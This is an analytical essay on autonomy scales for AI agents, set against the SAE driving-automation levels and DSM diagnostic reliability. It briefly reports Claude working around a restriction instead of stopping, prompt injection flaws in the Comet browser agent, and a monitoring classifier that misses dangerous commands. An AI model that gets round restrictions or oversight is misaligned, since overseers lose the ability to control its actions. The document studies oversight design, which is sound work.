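The Index covers widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 12 chat applications with tools, five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms that businesses use to build agents for their own workflows. They filled in 45 fields for each product, from its price and legal owner to its approval rules and safety tests. One field was the product's level on Feng's scale of user roles, from operator (Level 1) to observer (Level 5). Kevin Feng, who devised the scale with two colleagues, also co-authored the Index.

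Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents, websites and demos, and did not test how the agents behave. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. A level in the Index therefore mostly reflects what a developer has published. For platforms that let customers build agents, they rated the most capable agent a customer could readily set up, so a typical customer's agent may be less autonomous than the Index suggests.

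Ordinary chat assistants, such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, are at Levels 1 to 3 because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents are at Levels 4 and 5. Users can do little to steer two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, until the agent has finished.

Enterprise platforms have separate levels for design and use. The AI features that help a customer design an agent are at Level 1 or 2. An incoming email or a database change can trigger the finished agent, which often works at Levels 3 to 5 with no human involved in the task. Because these levels describe different software, a manager who tries the design tool learns little about how independently the finished agent will work.

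HubSpot's Breeze, for example, is at Levels 1 to 3 during design and Level 5 in use. Its actions need approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent in four products, including Breeze. Feng's original scheme gives a Level 5 user an emergency off switch, but the Index's instructions describe Level 5 as leaving "no means for user involvement". Someone who knew only the original scheme would expect Breeze to have an off switch.

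### Ranges and rules

ChatGPT Agent, which works in its own virtual browser, is at Levels 2 to 4. It needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying online. Claude Code is at Levels 1 to 4, depending on its mode. In plan mode it is much like a simple chatbot, but with automatic approval it can take many steps without asking the user.

Suppose a law required an outside safety test for every agent at Level 4 or above. The table shows which products it would cover if regulators used the lowest or the highest level in each range.

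| Product | Level in the Index | Covered by its lowest level? | Covered by its highest level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 2 to 4 | No | Yes |
| Claude Code | 1 to 4 | No | Yes |
| Comet | 4 to 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Breeze, during design | 1 to 3 | No | No |
| Breeze, in use | 5 | Yes | Yes |

If regulators used each product's highest level, the law would cover all four products in some form and do little to separate them. They would also treat an engineer who uses only Claude Code's plan mode as the user of a Level 4 agent. If they used the lowest level, a developer could escape the test by adding a low-autonomy mode that nobody uses.

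Regulators could instead use the level of the default setting, but developers can change defaults quickly. When Staufer and colleagues compiled the Index, Claude Code asked by default before it edited files or ran commands. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had pinned another default. The Index's entry on approvals was out of date less than eight months after its cut-off, but Levels 1 to 4 would still have been a correct range for Claude Code. A range that wide can stay correct even after a major change in who checks the agent's actions.

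Regulators could avoid the problem by writing the rule for a mode instead of a product. For example, they could require a test before a developer releases any mode that lets an agent spend money without a human's approval. The rule would cover such a mode of ChatGPT Agent, if OpenAI offered one, but not its other modes.

Ranges can also be hard to interpret. Claude Code's range reflects real differences between its modes, but a range of 4 to 5, like Comet's, could mean either that the agent's independence varies or that the rater couldn't decide. A regulator would need to ask which mode people use in the first case and look for more evidence in the second. Ranges are also hard to rank. Staufer and colleagues describe Comet's autonomy as the highest in the Index, although Breeze is at Level 5 in use. Comet comes first only if Breeze's design stage also counts.

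### What the levels made visible

Staufer and colleagues found no safety tests of the Comet agent itself, no testing by outsiders and no documented sandbox. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads. But security researchers found several prompt injection vulnerabilities in Comet during 2025. Comet's users had very little chance to intervene, and outsiders had little evidence about what the agent would do without intervention.

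This is the best evidence so far that a rough level can help an overseer. Comet's level gave readers a reason to check its safety entries first, and they would have had that reason at either Level 4 or Level 5. Overseers can tolerate an error of one level when deciding what to check first, though often not when applying a legal threshold.

Staufer and colleagues also found less public safety information about browser agents and enterprise platforms, the two groups whose agents can work with the least supervision, than about chat products. The Index has 240 safety fields, eight for each product, and they found no public information for 135 of them. The missing share was 44% for chat products, 60% for browser agents and 66% for enterprise platforms.

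Within a group, though, the level was a poor guide to how much a developer had published. Claude Code can reach Level 4, yet it was the only product with information in all eight fields. Manus, another chat product, had information in only one. A developer with an empty field may still have done testing and kept the results private.

Staufer and colleagues identified five products, including Comet, whose users can't easily intervene during a run. A yes-or-no column for whether users can easily intervene would have revealed much of the same problem without any levels. The levels did make it easier to compare a browser agent with a chatbot or a business platform, which is a modest benefit for a regulator with thirty products to examine and little time.

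### How people supervise the same product

Staufer and colleagues show how much independence a product's documents describe, but not how closely anyone watches the product. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy provides some evidence on how closely people watch, using records of Claude Code use from late 2025 and early 2026. The study measured turns, which run from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

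Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The cut-off for the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. The increase was steady and didn't jump whenever Anthropic released a new model, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust Claude with longer tasks.

Running time is still a poor substitute for an autonomy level. Anthropic offers a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If generating output took up all of a 40-minute turn, fast mode would shorten the turn to 16 minutes without making the agent any less independent.

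Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Whether experienced users supervise less or more therefore depends on whether we count approvals or interruptions.

Anthropic thinks experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that these users catch more mistakes. About a third of interruptions gave Claude corrections or missing technical context, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks. And people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the product more from the start, since those who disliked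 it probably stopped using it.

Automatic approval is a setting, so some of these people were using the product in different modes. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence about a single setting, because every tester had to approve or refuse commands and only some refused the dangerous one. A reviewer who looked only at the setting would have recorded a human check for every tester.

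*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and warns that people stop paying close attention after many approvals. The 93% figure doesn't prove this, because most of the actions may have deserved approval. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that Anthropic's classifier also misses some dangerous commands.

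Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. Such a requirement would slow down a product Anthropic sells, so the company has an interest in the answer. Even so, a rule that only required an approval prompt would not have distinguished the testers who refused the dangerous command from those who let it through.

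How closely people supervise an agent depends on the task as well as the user. Among agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Involvement may be lower on complex tasks because approving every step of a long task is impractical. An assessor who watched an agent fix single lines of code would overestimate how closely people supervise it when it writes a whole program.

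Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on real use is concentrated in a handful of AI developers. Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of Claude use, but collected the data itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measures of how well people oversee agents inside the company, and describes plans to bring in outside evaluators. Until others have such access, a regulator setting levels based on observed supervision would have to rely largely on the developer's own records.

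### When agents do less or more than people allow

An agent may use less autonomy than people have authorised. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason it stopped was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation.

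These pauses can make an agent safer than its permissions suggest, but overseers shouldn't rely on them. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. A new model could also ask less often under the same permissions, without anyone having to approve the change.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in Anthropic staff's Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An August rating based on how much help the agent received would have underestimated its independence by December.

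Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It compares the longest turns, which then lasted about 42 minutes, with an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a human nearly five hours. Anthropic admits that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first is how long the agent ran and the second is how long a human would need. The record of its own staff better supports the claim, although it covers only one company.

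Agents can also exceed their authority. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A permission level therefore records what people decided to allow, and overseers need other evidence to know whether the agent stayed within it.

ExxonMobil's separate scales for capability and permission would not reveal this gap either, because neither records what an agent does in use. A company could add a third entry for observed behaviour, drawn from activity logs. If an agent that should wait for approval acted without it twice in a month, the reviewer would see both incidents listed next to the agent's permission level.

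### One person with many agents

Most autonomy scales describe one agent and one user. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) argues that a single scale worked fairly well in early 2026 but works poorly now that people run many agents at once. He separates agency (how much to let one agent do on its own) from orchestration (how well a person can coordinate many agents), which a single scale combines.

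At the low end of orchestration, a person works with one agent. In the middle, several agents work in separate copies of the code. At the high end, a coordinating agent takes tasks from a queue and hands them out, and the person steps in only when something fails.

An engineer might leave one agent working overnight to make a web page load faster, while a colleague runs twenty agents that all ask before doing anything consequential. The first engineer has given an agent more freedom, but the second has more agents to supervise. Osmani still uses a six-level ladder alongside his two axes, and the second engineer fits two of its levels. Each agent is at Level 1, where an agent asks before consequential actions, but working with many agents in parallel is Level 4.

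The number of agents also affects how useful each approval is. If each of the twenty agents asks for approval every five minutes, the engineer gets a request every 15 seconds. A reviewer who assessed any one agent would correctly report that a human approves its actions, just as they would if the engineer had only that agent and five minutes for each request.

The engineer could have another agent handle some of the requests, as Codex's Auto-review does with certain approvals in Osmani's example. The user on Feng's scale can be another agent, so twenty agents that wait for a manager agent's approval could keep the same level as twenty that wait for a human's. To notice the difference, an assessor would have to rate the whole arrangement, as ExxonMobil's reviewers did with their drilling-data system.

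Osmani also observes that engineers normally move between several levels in a day, sometimes within one task. This is a practitioner's account without measurements. Anthropic's data can't supply them for agents that customers build on its models, because Anthropic has no reliable way to group those customers' separate requests into sessions. However, a company could record how many of its own agents each employee supervises and how many approval requests each employee receives in an hour. A reviewer could use both figures without first agreeing on a level.

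## The record of the driving-automation levels

Carmakers and regulators settled on one set of levels for automated driving and have used it for more than a decade. SAE International publishes the levels in a standard called J3016, which it has revised three times. Lawmakers have attached duties to the levels, and companies have invented unofficial levels between the official ones.

### From three scales to one

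The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published five levels of automation in May 2013 in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*. They ran from 0, with no automation, to 4, where the car drives a whole trip and nobody has to be available to take over. Several states wanted to host tests of self-driving cars and had asked NHTSA for advice. NHTSA also found that people were confusing crash-avoidance systems, cars that exchange signals with each other and cars that drive themselves.

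The German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published its own levels the same year in a study of the legal consequences of automation. SAE's committee discussed them with BASt and adopted most of the scheme for J3016, which SAE issued in January 2014. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the most recent edition of J3016, the committee wanted to build on existing work and change only what was necessary. BASt's top level was for a car that could recognise its limits and bring itself to a safe stop. SAE added a sixth, higher level for a car that could drive anywhere a person could.

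For a while, the same car could have different levels on the NHTSA and SAE scales. NHTSA counted electronic stability control, which briefly brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, as Level 1. It had required this technology on all new light vehicles since the 2011 model year, so every new American car was at least Level 1 on its scale. SAE's J3016 leaves out systems that act only momentarily, so a car with only stability control is at Level 0.

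In September 2016, the US Department of Transportation adopted J3016 for its policy on automated vehicles, replacing the levels NHTSA had introduced three years earlier. NHTSA's levels were probably easy to drop because the 2013 statement only made recommendations, so few rules depended on them. Under the new policy, manufacturers would determine the level of their own systems, and NHTSA would tell them if it disagreed, as Mobility Engineering Tech reported in *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*.

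### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

SAE's J3016 classifies a system by how it divides the work of driving between a person and a machine. That work includes steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing a destination. The classification also depends on who takes over when the system fails or reaches conditions it can't handle. SAE calls this takeover the *fallback*.

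| Level | SAE's name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
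| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who must be ready | Limited conditions |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat can stop watching the road but must respond when the car signals for help. The car must keep driving for at least several seconds after signaling. At Level 4, the car must be able to stop safely by itself if nobody responds, so the person could be asleep.

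A car that can usually pull over by itself may still be at Level 3, because a Level 4 car must be able to stop safely by itself every time. In an interview with SAE International, Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave the example of a system that fails on a bridge with no hard shoulder, where the car may need a person to take over.

SAE calls the person in the driver's seat a driver at Levels 0 to 2, a "fallback-ready user" at Level 3 and a passenger at Levels 4 and 5. Going from Level 1 to Level 2 relieves the driver of some work, but the driver still has to watch the road. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters much more, and SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the 2014 edition, already singled it out.

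Koopman (2021), who works on vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blames much of the public confusion about the levels on their engineering point of view. *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* proposes categories based on the driver's responsibilities instead. SAE's three roles would be a good start for a public label, because drivers could learn three words more easily than six numbers and could tell from each word what to do.

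### Three revisions, the same six numbers

SAE International released the first revision of J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), on 30 September 2016, ten days after the US policy that adopted J3016. The revision kept the levels' names, numbers and basic distinctions but rewrote much of the explanation around them.

SAE made clear in 2016 that a level belongs to a feature while that feature is switched on. One car might have a Level 2 feature for highways and a Level 4 feature for parking, so the car as a whole has no level. The AI Agent Index put Claude Code at Levels 1 to 4. Under SAE's rule, each mode of Claude Code would have its own level, and the product as a whole would not have one.

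The 2016 edition also introduced the term *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, such as the type of road, the weather, the speed and the time of day. SAE had previously used "driving mode" for much of this, but later advised against that term because it left out many relevant conditions.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) tried to correct some frequent misunderstandings. It called the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", so readers should not assume that Level 4 is better or more sophisticated than Level 3, or that it will arrive later. It also defined "driver support" as a general term for features at Levels 1 and 2.

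In 2018, after debate, the committee left open whether the category of vehicles built only for automated driving should include Level 3 vehicles that rely on a remote person to take over. It limited the category to Levels 4 and 5 for the time being and promised to revisit the question in the next edition, which it would write with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

In that edition, published in 2021, the joint committee removed some American jargon and grouped the levels more prominently into "driver support" (Levels 1 and 2) and "automated driving" (Levels 3 to 5). It also clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4, including the role of remote staff, which Wendling called one of the thorniest issues. She described a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. If someone in a control room steers the car around it with a joystick, that is remote driving, and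 the car is at Level 3. If that person only sends instructions and the car steers itself, that is remote assistance, and the car is at Level 4.

An overseer of AI agents could use that distinction too. When an agent gets stuck, a person might give it advice or take over the task, and a log that recorded only "human involved" would not show which.

SAE's claim that the levels are nominal, meaning that they are labels without an order, is only partly convincing. From Level 0 to Level 4, they are ordered by how much of the work the machine does. SAE's own wording also implies an order. In 2021 it refers to the "lower two" and "upper three" levels, and the headings say "Level or Category" but still give each one a number. It explains that one impassable road would not get a Level 5 feature "demoted" to Level 4, and it lists a "step-wise progression" among its improvements to BASt's scheme. SAE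 is more convincing when it denies that a higher level is always harder to build.

No later edition seems to have appeared by December 2026. One catalogue lists ISO's version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, as due for revision. SAE's policy is to review each technical report at least every five years, so a review of J3016 was due by April 2026.

Most people have never read J3016, which had grown to 41 pages by 2021, and are more likely to have seen SAE's one-page chart. Heavy Duty Trucking describes a version that uses blue and green to separate the levels that need human supervision from those that don't. When SAE announced the 2021 edition, it updated the chart's trademark guidance but kept the description of the levels unchanged from 2019. Wendling said the designers tried hard to make a purely graphical version but found no correct way to draw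 the task of watching the road and responding. Drivers most need to understand that task, because it separates Level 2 from Level 3.

### What a level leaves out about the road

SAE acknowledges that a system's role is separate from its operating conditions, but for simplicity J3016 "collapses these two axes" into one scale. Levels 1 to 4 all cover systems with limited operational design domains, whether the limit is a single fenced track or every motorway in a country.

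Driverless airport shuttles have been at Level 4 for decades. They follow a fixed course, and barriers keep everything else out of the way. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build, despite its lower level. SAE therefore says that an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 needs both the level and the operational design domain, a combination it calls a *usage specification*. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the levels, also presents the two together, contrasting a feature for motorway traffic jams with one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather.

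Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in its operating conditions, so the top step of the scale measures something different from the steps below it. A Level 5 car may still stop in a white-out snowstorm, since a human driver couldn't continue either. SAE would also allow a Level 5 car to be limited to the United States for legal or commercial reasons, but not because it was technically unable to drive in Canada.

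A usage specification for an agent might be "acts without approval, inside this folder, with no network access". An agent that acts alone in a sealed test environment is more like the airport shuttle than one that acts alone on the open web, which has to deal with whatever it finds there.

### The Level 2 boundary

Under J3016, a car's manufacturer decides which level a feature has. SAE states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", because no set of tests could conclusively establish one. The level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and what it tells users to do, so outsiders need the manufacturer's help to identify it. The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* set out a method for classifying features by SAE level, and found that classifying a feature correctly would require the manufacturer's description of how to use it.

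This rule can give different levels to cars that behave alike. When a company tests a robotaxi with a safety driver who watches the road at all times, SAE counts the feature as Level 4 if the company intends it to work without that driver. A customer's car might make the same turns and stop at the same lights, also with a driver watching, but it is at Level 2 if its manufacturer intends the driver to keep watching. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* therefore distinguishes Level 2 by the manufacturer's statement that a human is responsible for safety.

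This rule is reasonable for a glossary, because engineers need to know what a system is for, and a Level 4 design is still a Level 4 design while its prototype needs supervision. The rule causes more trouble when a law depends on it.

California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles applied to vehicles with features at Levels 3 to 5. Companies testing them had to report crashes and the times a safety driver took over. Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles in 2020 that its feature for city streets, part of a package it sold as "Full Self-Driving", was Level 2. Tesla's customers could therefore use it on public roads without Tesla having to file those reports.

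Tesla's classification followed J3016, since the company told drivers to supervise the feature at all times. The name "Full Self-Driving" suggested that they didn't need to. In December 2025, the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had used that name and "Autopilot" deceptively in its marketing. The ruling did not raise the system's level.

Autopilot's Level 2 classification did not fully protect Tesla in court either. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned the company a third of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash involving a car on Autopilot, and the rest to the driver. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* notes that people often presume the supervising driver is responsible for any crash, even when the car was steering. The jury also considered Tesla's conduct, which J3016 does not cover.

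In June 2021, NHTSA reduced its dependence on the boundary between Level 2 systems and automated driving systems by ordering companies to report serious crashes if either kind of system had been on shortly before impact. Companies also had to report minor crashes for automated driving systems, so the manufacturer's classification still affected how much NHTSA learned. But even a misclassified feature would appear in the records if it was involved in a serious crash. Regulators of agents could likewise require incident reports at every level and reserve only the more demanding duties for the higher ones.

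The boundary also led companies to use labels just below it, such as "Level 2+" for systems that do much more than keep a car in its lane. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* in November that Mercedes-Benz was about to offer drivers in some California cities a "point-to-point" driver-assistance system. Because the driver must supervise it, the system is at Level 2, the same level as one that only follows a marked lane at a set speed.

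SAE's J3016 rules out fractional levels such as 2.5, and Wendling insisted that "there is no such thing as Level 2-Plus". Her objection is reasonable, because drivers might take the plus sign to mean that they can pay a little less attention, when Level 2 still requires them to watch the road all the time. But buyers also reasonably want to know whether a system can drive across a city, and they can't learn that from the Level 2 label. SAE could give them that information by asking manufacturers to publish the operational design domain and a list of manoeuvres next to the level.

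Wendling expected liability and competitors to discourage companies from passing off a Level 2 feature as Level 3. Those pressures may deter false claims, but "Level 2+" is harder to challenge because the "Level 2" part is true and the plus sign has no official meaning.

Buyers also can't tell from a level whether the car checks that they are watching the road. SAE states that J3016 imposes no requirements, and *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) warns that a car that does only the minimum to qualify for either level is unlikely to be safe. Other SAE documents cover driver monitoring. Wendling said that every Level 2 system on the road had some form of it, but the quality varied. Drivers could defeat Tesla's steering-wheel sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel, while Cadillac's Super Cruise used a camera pointed at the driver's face.

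Feng's scale for agents has the same weakness, because its levels also depend on the developer's design. If a law put heavy duties on developers of Level 5 agents, a developer could avoid them by adding an approval step that users click through.

### Laws with and without the levels

China uses levels in its new safety standard for automated driving. According to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), the standard is mandatory, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers vehicles with Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Manufacturers must carry out simulations, track tests and road tests. A car with a Level 3 system must also monitor whether its driver is ready to take over.

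That last requirement is a good use of a level. The definition of Level 3 requires a person who can take over, so a duty to check on that person follows directly from it. A rule that set insurance premiums by level would have much less support, because the definitions don't cover how often a system crashes.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which Soder and colleagues use as a model for agents, doesn't use numbered levels. A car passes the Act's self-driving test if it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. This puts the legal boundary close to the one between Levels 2 and 3. But a manufacturer's declaration isn't enough to make a car legally self-driving, because the government must first authorise it.

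A manufacturer could still avoid having a car classified as self-driving by telling drivers to keep watching, as Tesla did in California. A separate provision of the Act addresses part of this problem by restricting marketing that could make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself. The Act therefore covers both the name and the classification, which California handled through separate rules.

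The United Nations approved a global regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. *Automated driving global code greenlit* (Ma, 2026) describes manufacturers' duties to manage and document safety, test their systems and monitor them after sale. The article mentions no levels, though the regulation itself may still use them. Either way, duties of this kind don't need six levels, because lawmakers only have to decide which systems count as automated driving. J3016 defines these as systems that do all of the driving while they are switched on.

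NHTSA can also seek a recall at any level of automation when a defect creates an unreasonable risk, whoever is supposed to be watching the road. In 2016, the U.S. Department of Transportation aimed its policy mainly at cars that can take full control in some circumstances, but it released guidance on recalls at the same time. Under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the driver-attention checks in Autopilot, which was a Level 2 system before and after the recall.

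### Faults in the text and faults in its use

Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, social researchers who spent three years interviewing developers of self-driving cars, put much of the blame on the levels themselves. They argue that a numbered scale suggests automation advances in a straight line, replaces people as it goes and improves with each step. They say it also distracts from the roads, infrastructure and other road users a system depends on. They point out that Waymo's cars on public roads in Arizona and slow shuttles on a separate track at Heathrow Airport were both called Level 4, although they had little in common.

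Stayton and Stilgoe think numbered scales have worked better for trains than for cars. Railways have four grades of automation, and London's Victoria line has run automatically since 1968. No other traffic uses its tracks, so the conditions hardly vary and a grade doesn't need to specify them. For cars, they want descriptions of the conditions each system needs, without numbers that imply a ranking.

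Eley, King and colleagues (2024) give a more favourable account in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, which SAE published for the standard's tenth anniversary. They argue that J3016 first gave engineers a shared vocabulary and then developed as the field learned. Later editions added human roles, fleet operations and remote assistance. Wendling defended the standard in a similar way, saying that critics couldn't even argue about the levels without J3016's language.

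The revisions partly support Eley and colleagues. SAE recorded an open question in 2018 and took it up in 2021, and its definitions became much more precise. But SAE applied these lessons to the definitions and notes and left the numbered ladder unchanged. Stayton and Stilgoe object mostly to the ladder, so the two accounts can both be right. Eley and colleagues also acknowledge that it has been hard to fit "hybrid visions" of automation into J3016, which is close to Stayton and Stilgoe's complaint that the levels leave little room for cooperation between people and machines.

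Some problems with the levels come from people not following J3016. If everyone followed it exactly, nobody would use the term "Level 2+" or give a whole car one level. SAE has told people not to do either, but they still do. The standard's use of numbers makes both mistakes easy, and few people would have thought of adding a plus sign to a name like "driver support".

Under the text of J3016, the Waymo cars and the Heathrow shuttles would still share a level. SAE chose that simplification knowingly and told readers to state the operational design domain as well. Leaving the domain out misuses J3016, but if the level doesn't make sense without it, the label should probably have included it.

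Prototypes with safety drivers would also remain at Level 4. Stayton and Stilgoe argued before the 2021 edition that, under SAE's definitions, such cars could be no higher than Level 3 while they needed a backup driver, but SAE explicitly rejected that reading in the 2021 edition. Companies that call these prototypes Level 4 are therefore using the term correctly, though a cyclist who hears "Level 4" might wrongly conclude that no one needs to watch the road anymore.

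SAE is also partly responsible for public confusion. Every edition of J3016 since at least 2016 has listed media and public discourse among the fields in which it should be useful, although Wendling called it an engineering standard that is "not really aimed at the general public". Since SAE's committee wanted journalists to use the levels, it should have expected them to read a scale from 0 to 5 as a ranking.

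It is harder to say who is responsible for the Level 2 problem. Tesla could classify its city-streets feature as Level 2 without breaking any of SAE's rules, so better compliance with J3016 would not have helped California. SAE called the levels "technical rather than legal" in 2014, but it also offered them as a way to decide which systems a law should cover. California's officials then chose which manufacturers had to report by using a boundary that depends on the manufacturer's intent. They could have kept SAE's vocabulary and still required reports from any company whose cars steer themselves through city traffic.

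## The record of the DSM's psychiatric categories

A carmaker can tell SAE what it built a feature to do, but psychiatrists have no comparable source for a patient's illness and, for most disorders, no blood test or scan. They therefore classify patients by how they behave and what they report. In the United States, psychiatrists use the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association (APA) first published in 1952 and has revised several times since.

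Clinicians use the manual to choose treatments and to tell one another what is wrong with a patient. Insurers use its diagnoses to decide what to pay for, schools use them to decide which children get extra help, and lawyers cite them in court. Researchers use them to choose whom to study. Hyman (2010), who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) from 1996 to 2001, describes these uses in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*. The APA's 2000 edition of the manual warned that a listed condition, such as pathological gambling, might not meet the legal definition of a mental disorder. Hyman doubted that such warnings, "if read at all", gave much protection.

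### Checklists in place of theory

The first two editions of the DSM gave short descriptions, many of which relied on psychoanalytic theory. The 1968 edition, for example, explained neurosis in terms of anxiety, which patients might control unconsciously. Two psychiatrists who accepted this theory could still disagree about who was neurotic, because neither could observe an unconscious process.

By the 1970s, schizophrenia appeared to be about twice as common in the United States as in Britain. As Hyman explains, American psychiatrists, unlike British ones, were giving the diagnosis to people with short illnesses. This difference in diagnosis affected treatment, because lithium helps people with bipolar disorder but not people with schizophrenia.

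The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer led the work on the third edition, DSM-III, which the APA published in 1980. Psychiatrists disagreed about what caused most disorders and had little evidence to settle it, so Spitzer's task force left causes out of most definitions. It wrote checklists of things a clinician could see or ask about, with rules for how many symptoms a patient had to have and for how long. A diagnosis of schizophrenia, for example, now required six months of continuous illness.

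Nobody had evidence for requiring six months of symptoms in particular to diagnose schizophrenia, and the World Health Organization's classification, the ICD, later required only one. But the six-month rule ended the apparent gap between the two countries. Some Americans diagnosed with schizophrenia turned out to fit bipolar disorder better and could try lithium. People who defend early levels for AI agents could fairly cite this case, since an arbitrary line helped some patients once everyone applied it.

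In field trials for DSM-III, pairs of clinicians diagnosed 281 adults. Kappa for the main disorders was 0.78 when both clinicians attended the same interview and 0.66 when they interviewed the patient separately. These figures slightly overstate agreement on specific diagnoses. Many diagnoses had fewer than six patients, so the researchers combined them into larger groups, such as all anxiety disorders. Two clinicians who chose different anxiety disorders could therefore still count as agreeing.

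### Two clinicians, one patient

Before publishing DSM-5 in 2013, the APA tested draft criteria at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) reports how often clinicians agreed. Each patient saw two clinicians on separate occasions, and neither clinician knew about any earlier diagnosis. The clinicians interviewed patients as they usually would, then completed a computerised symptom checklist. The researchers recruited extra patients with rarer disorders because a kappa based on a handful of cases would be too imprecise to use.

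Regier and colleagues obtained usable kappas for 15 diagnoses in adults and eight in children. They called 14 of these 23 results "good" or "very good" (a kappa of at least 0.40), six "questionable" and three "unacceptable". The table shows some of the best and worst.

| Diagnosis | Combined kappa | Kappa at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
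| Autism spectrum disorder, in children | 0.69 | 0.66 and 0.72 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.50 and 0.39 |
| Major depressive disorder, in adults | 0.28 | From 0.13 to 0.42 at four sites |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One site only |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, in adults | About 0 | 0.19 and −0.04 |

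The kappas at the top and bottom of the table can be converted into how often a second clinician would confirm the first one's diagnosis. At the Houston site, clinicians diagnosed major depression in 36% of patients, with a kappa of 0.25. A second clinician there would have confirmed the diagnosis about 52% of the time, compared with 36% by chance. At UCLA, where 19% of patients had major neurocognitive disorder and kappa was 0.80, a second clinician would have confirmed that diagnosis about 84% of the time.

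The criteria for major depression had not changed since the previous edition, DSM-IV, so new wording cannot explain its low figure. Regier and colleagues point to the patients. In the DSM-IV trials, highly trained clinicians had assessed carefully selected people, often by watching the same videotaped interview. The DSM-5 trials included people with several disorders. One clinician might diagnose a veteran with post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems, while another might decide that post-traumatic stress explained all the symptoms. They would agree on post-traumatic stress but disagree on the other diagnoses.

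For the same reason, level schemes for agents could do worse in ordinary use than in careful studies. A reviewer assessing a real agent has to consider several modes and tools, and two reviewers may disagree about which ones count.

Reliability also varied widely between sites using the same criteria. For mild neurocognitive disorder, kappa was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at UCLA. A test at the Mayo Clinic alone would have made the criteria look highly reliable.

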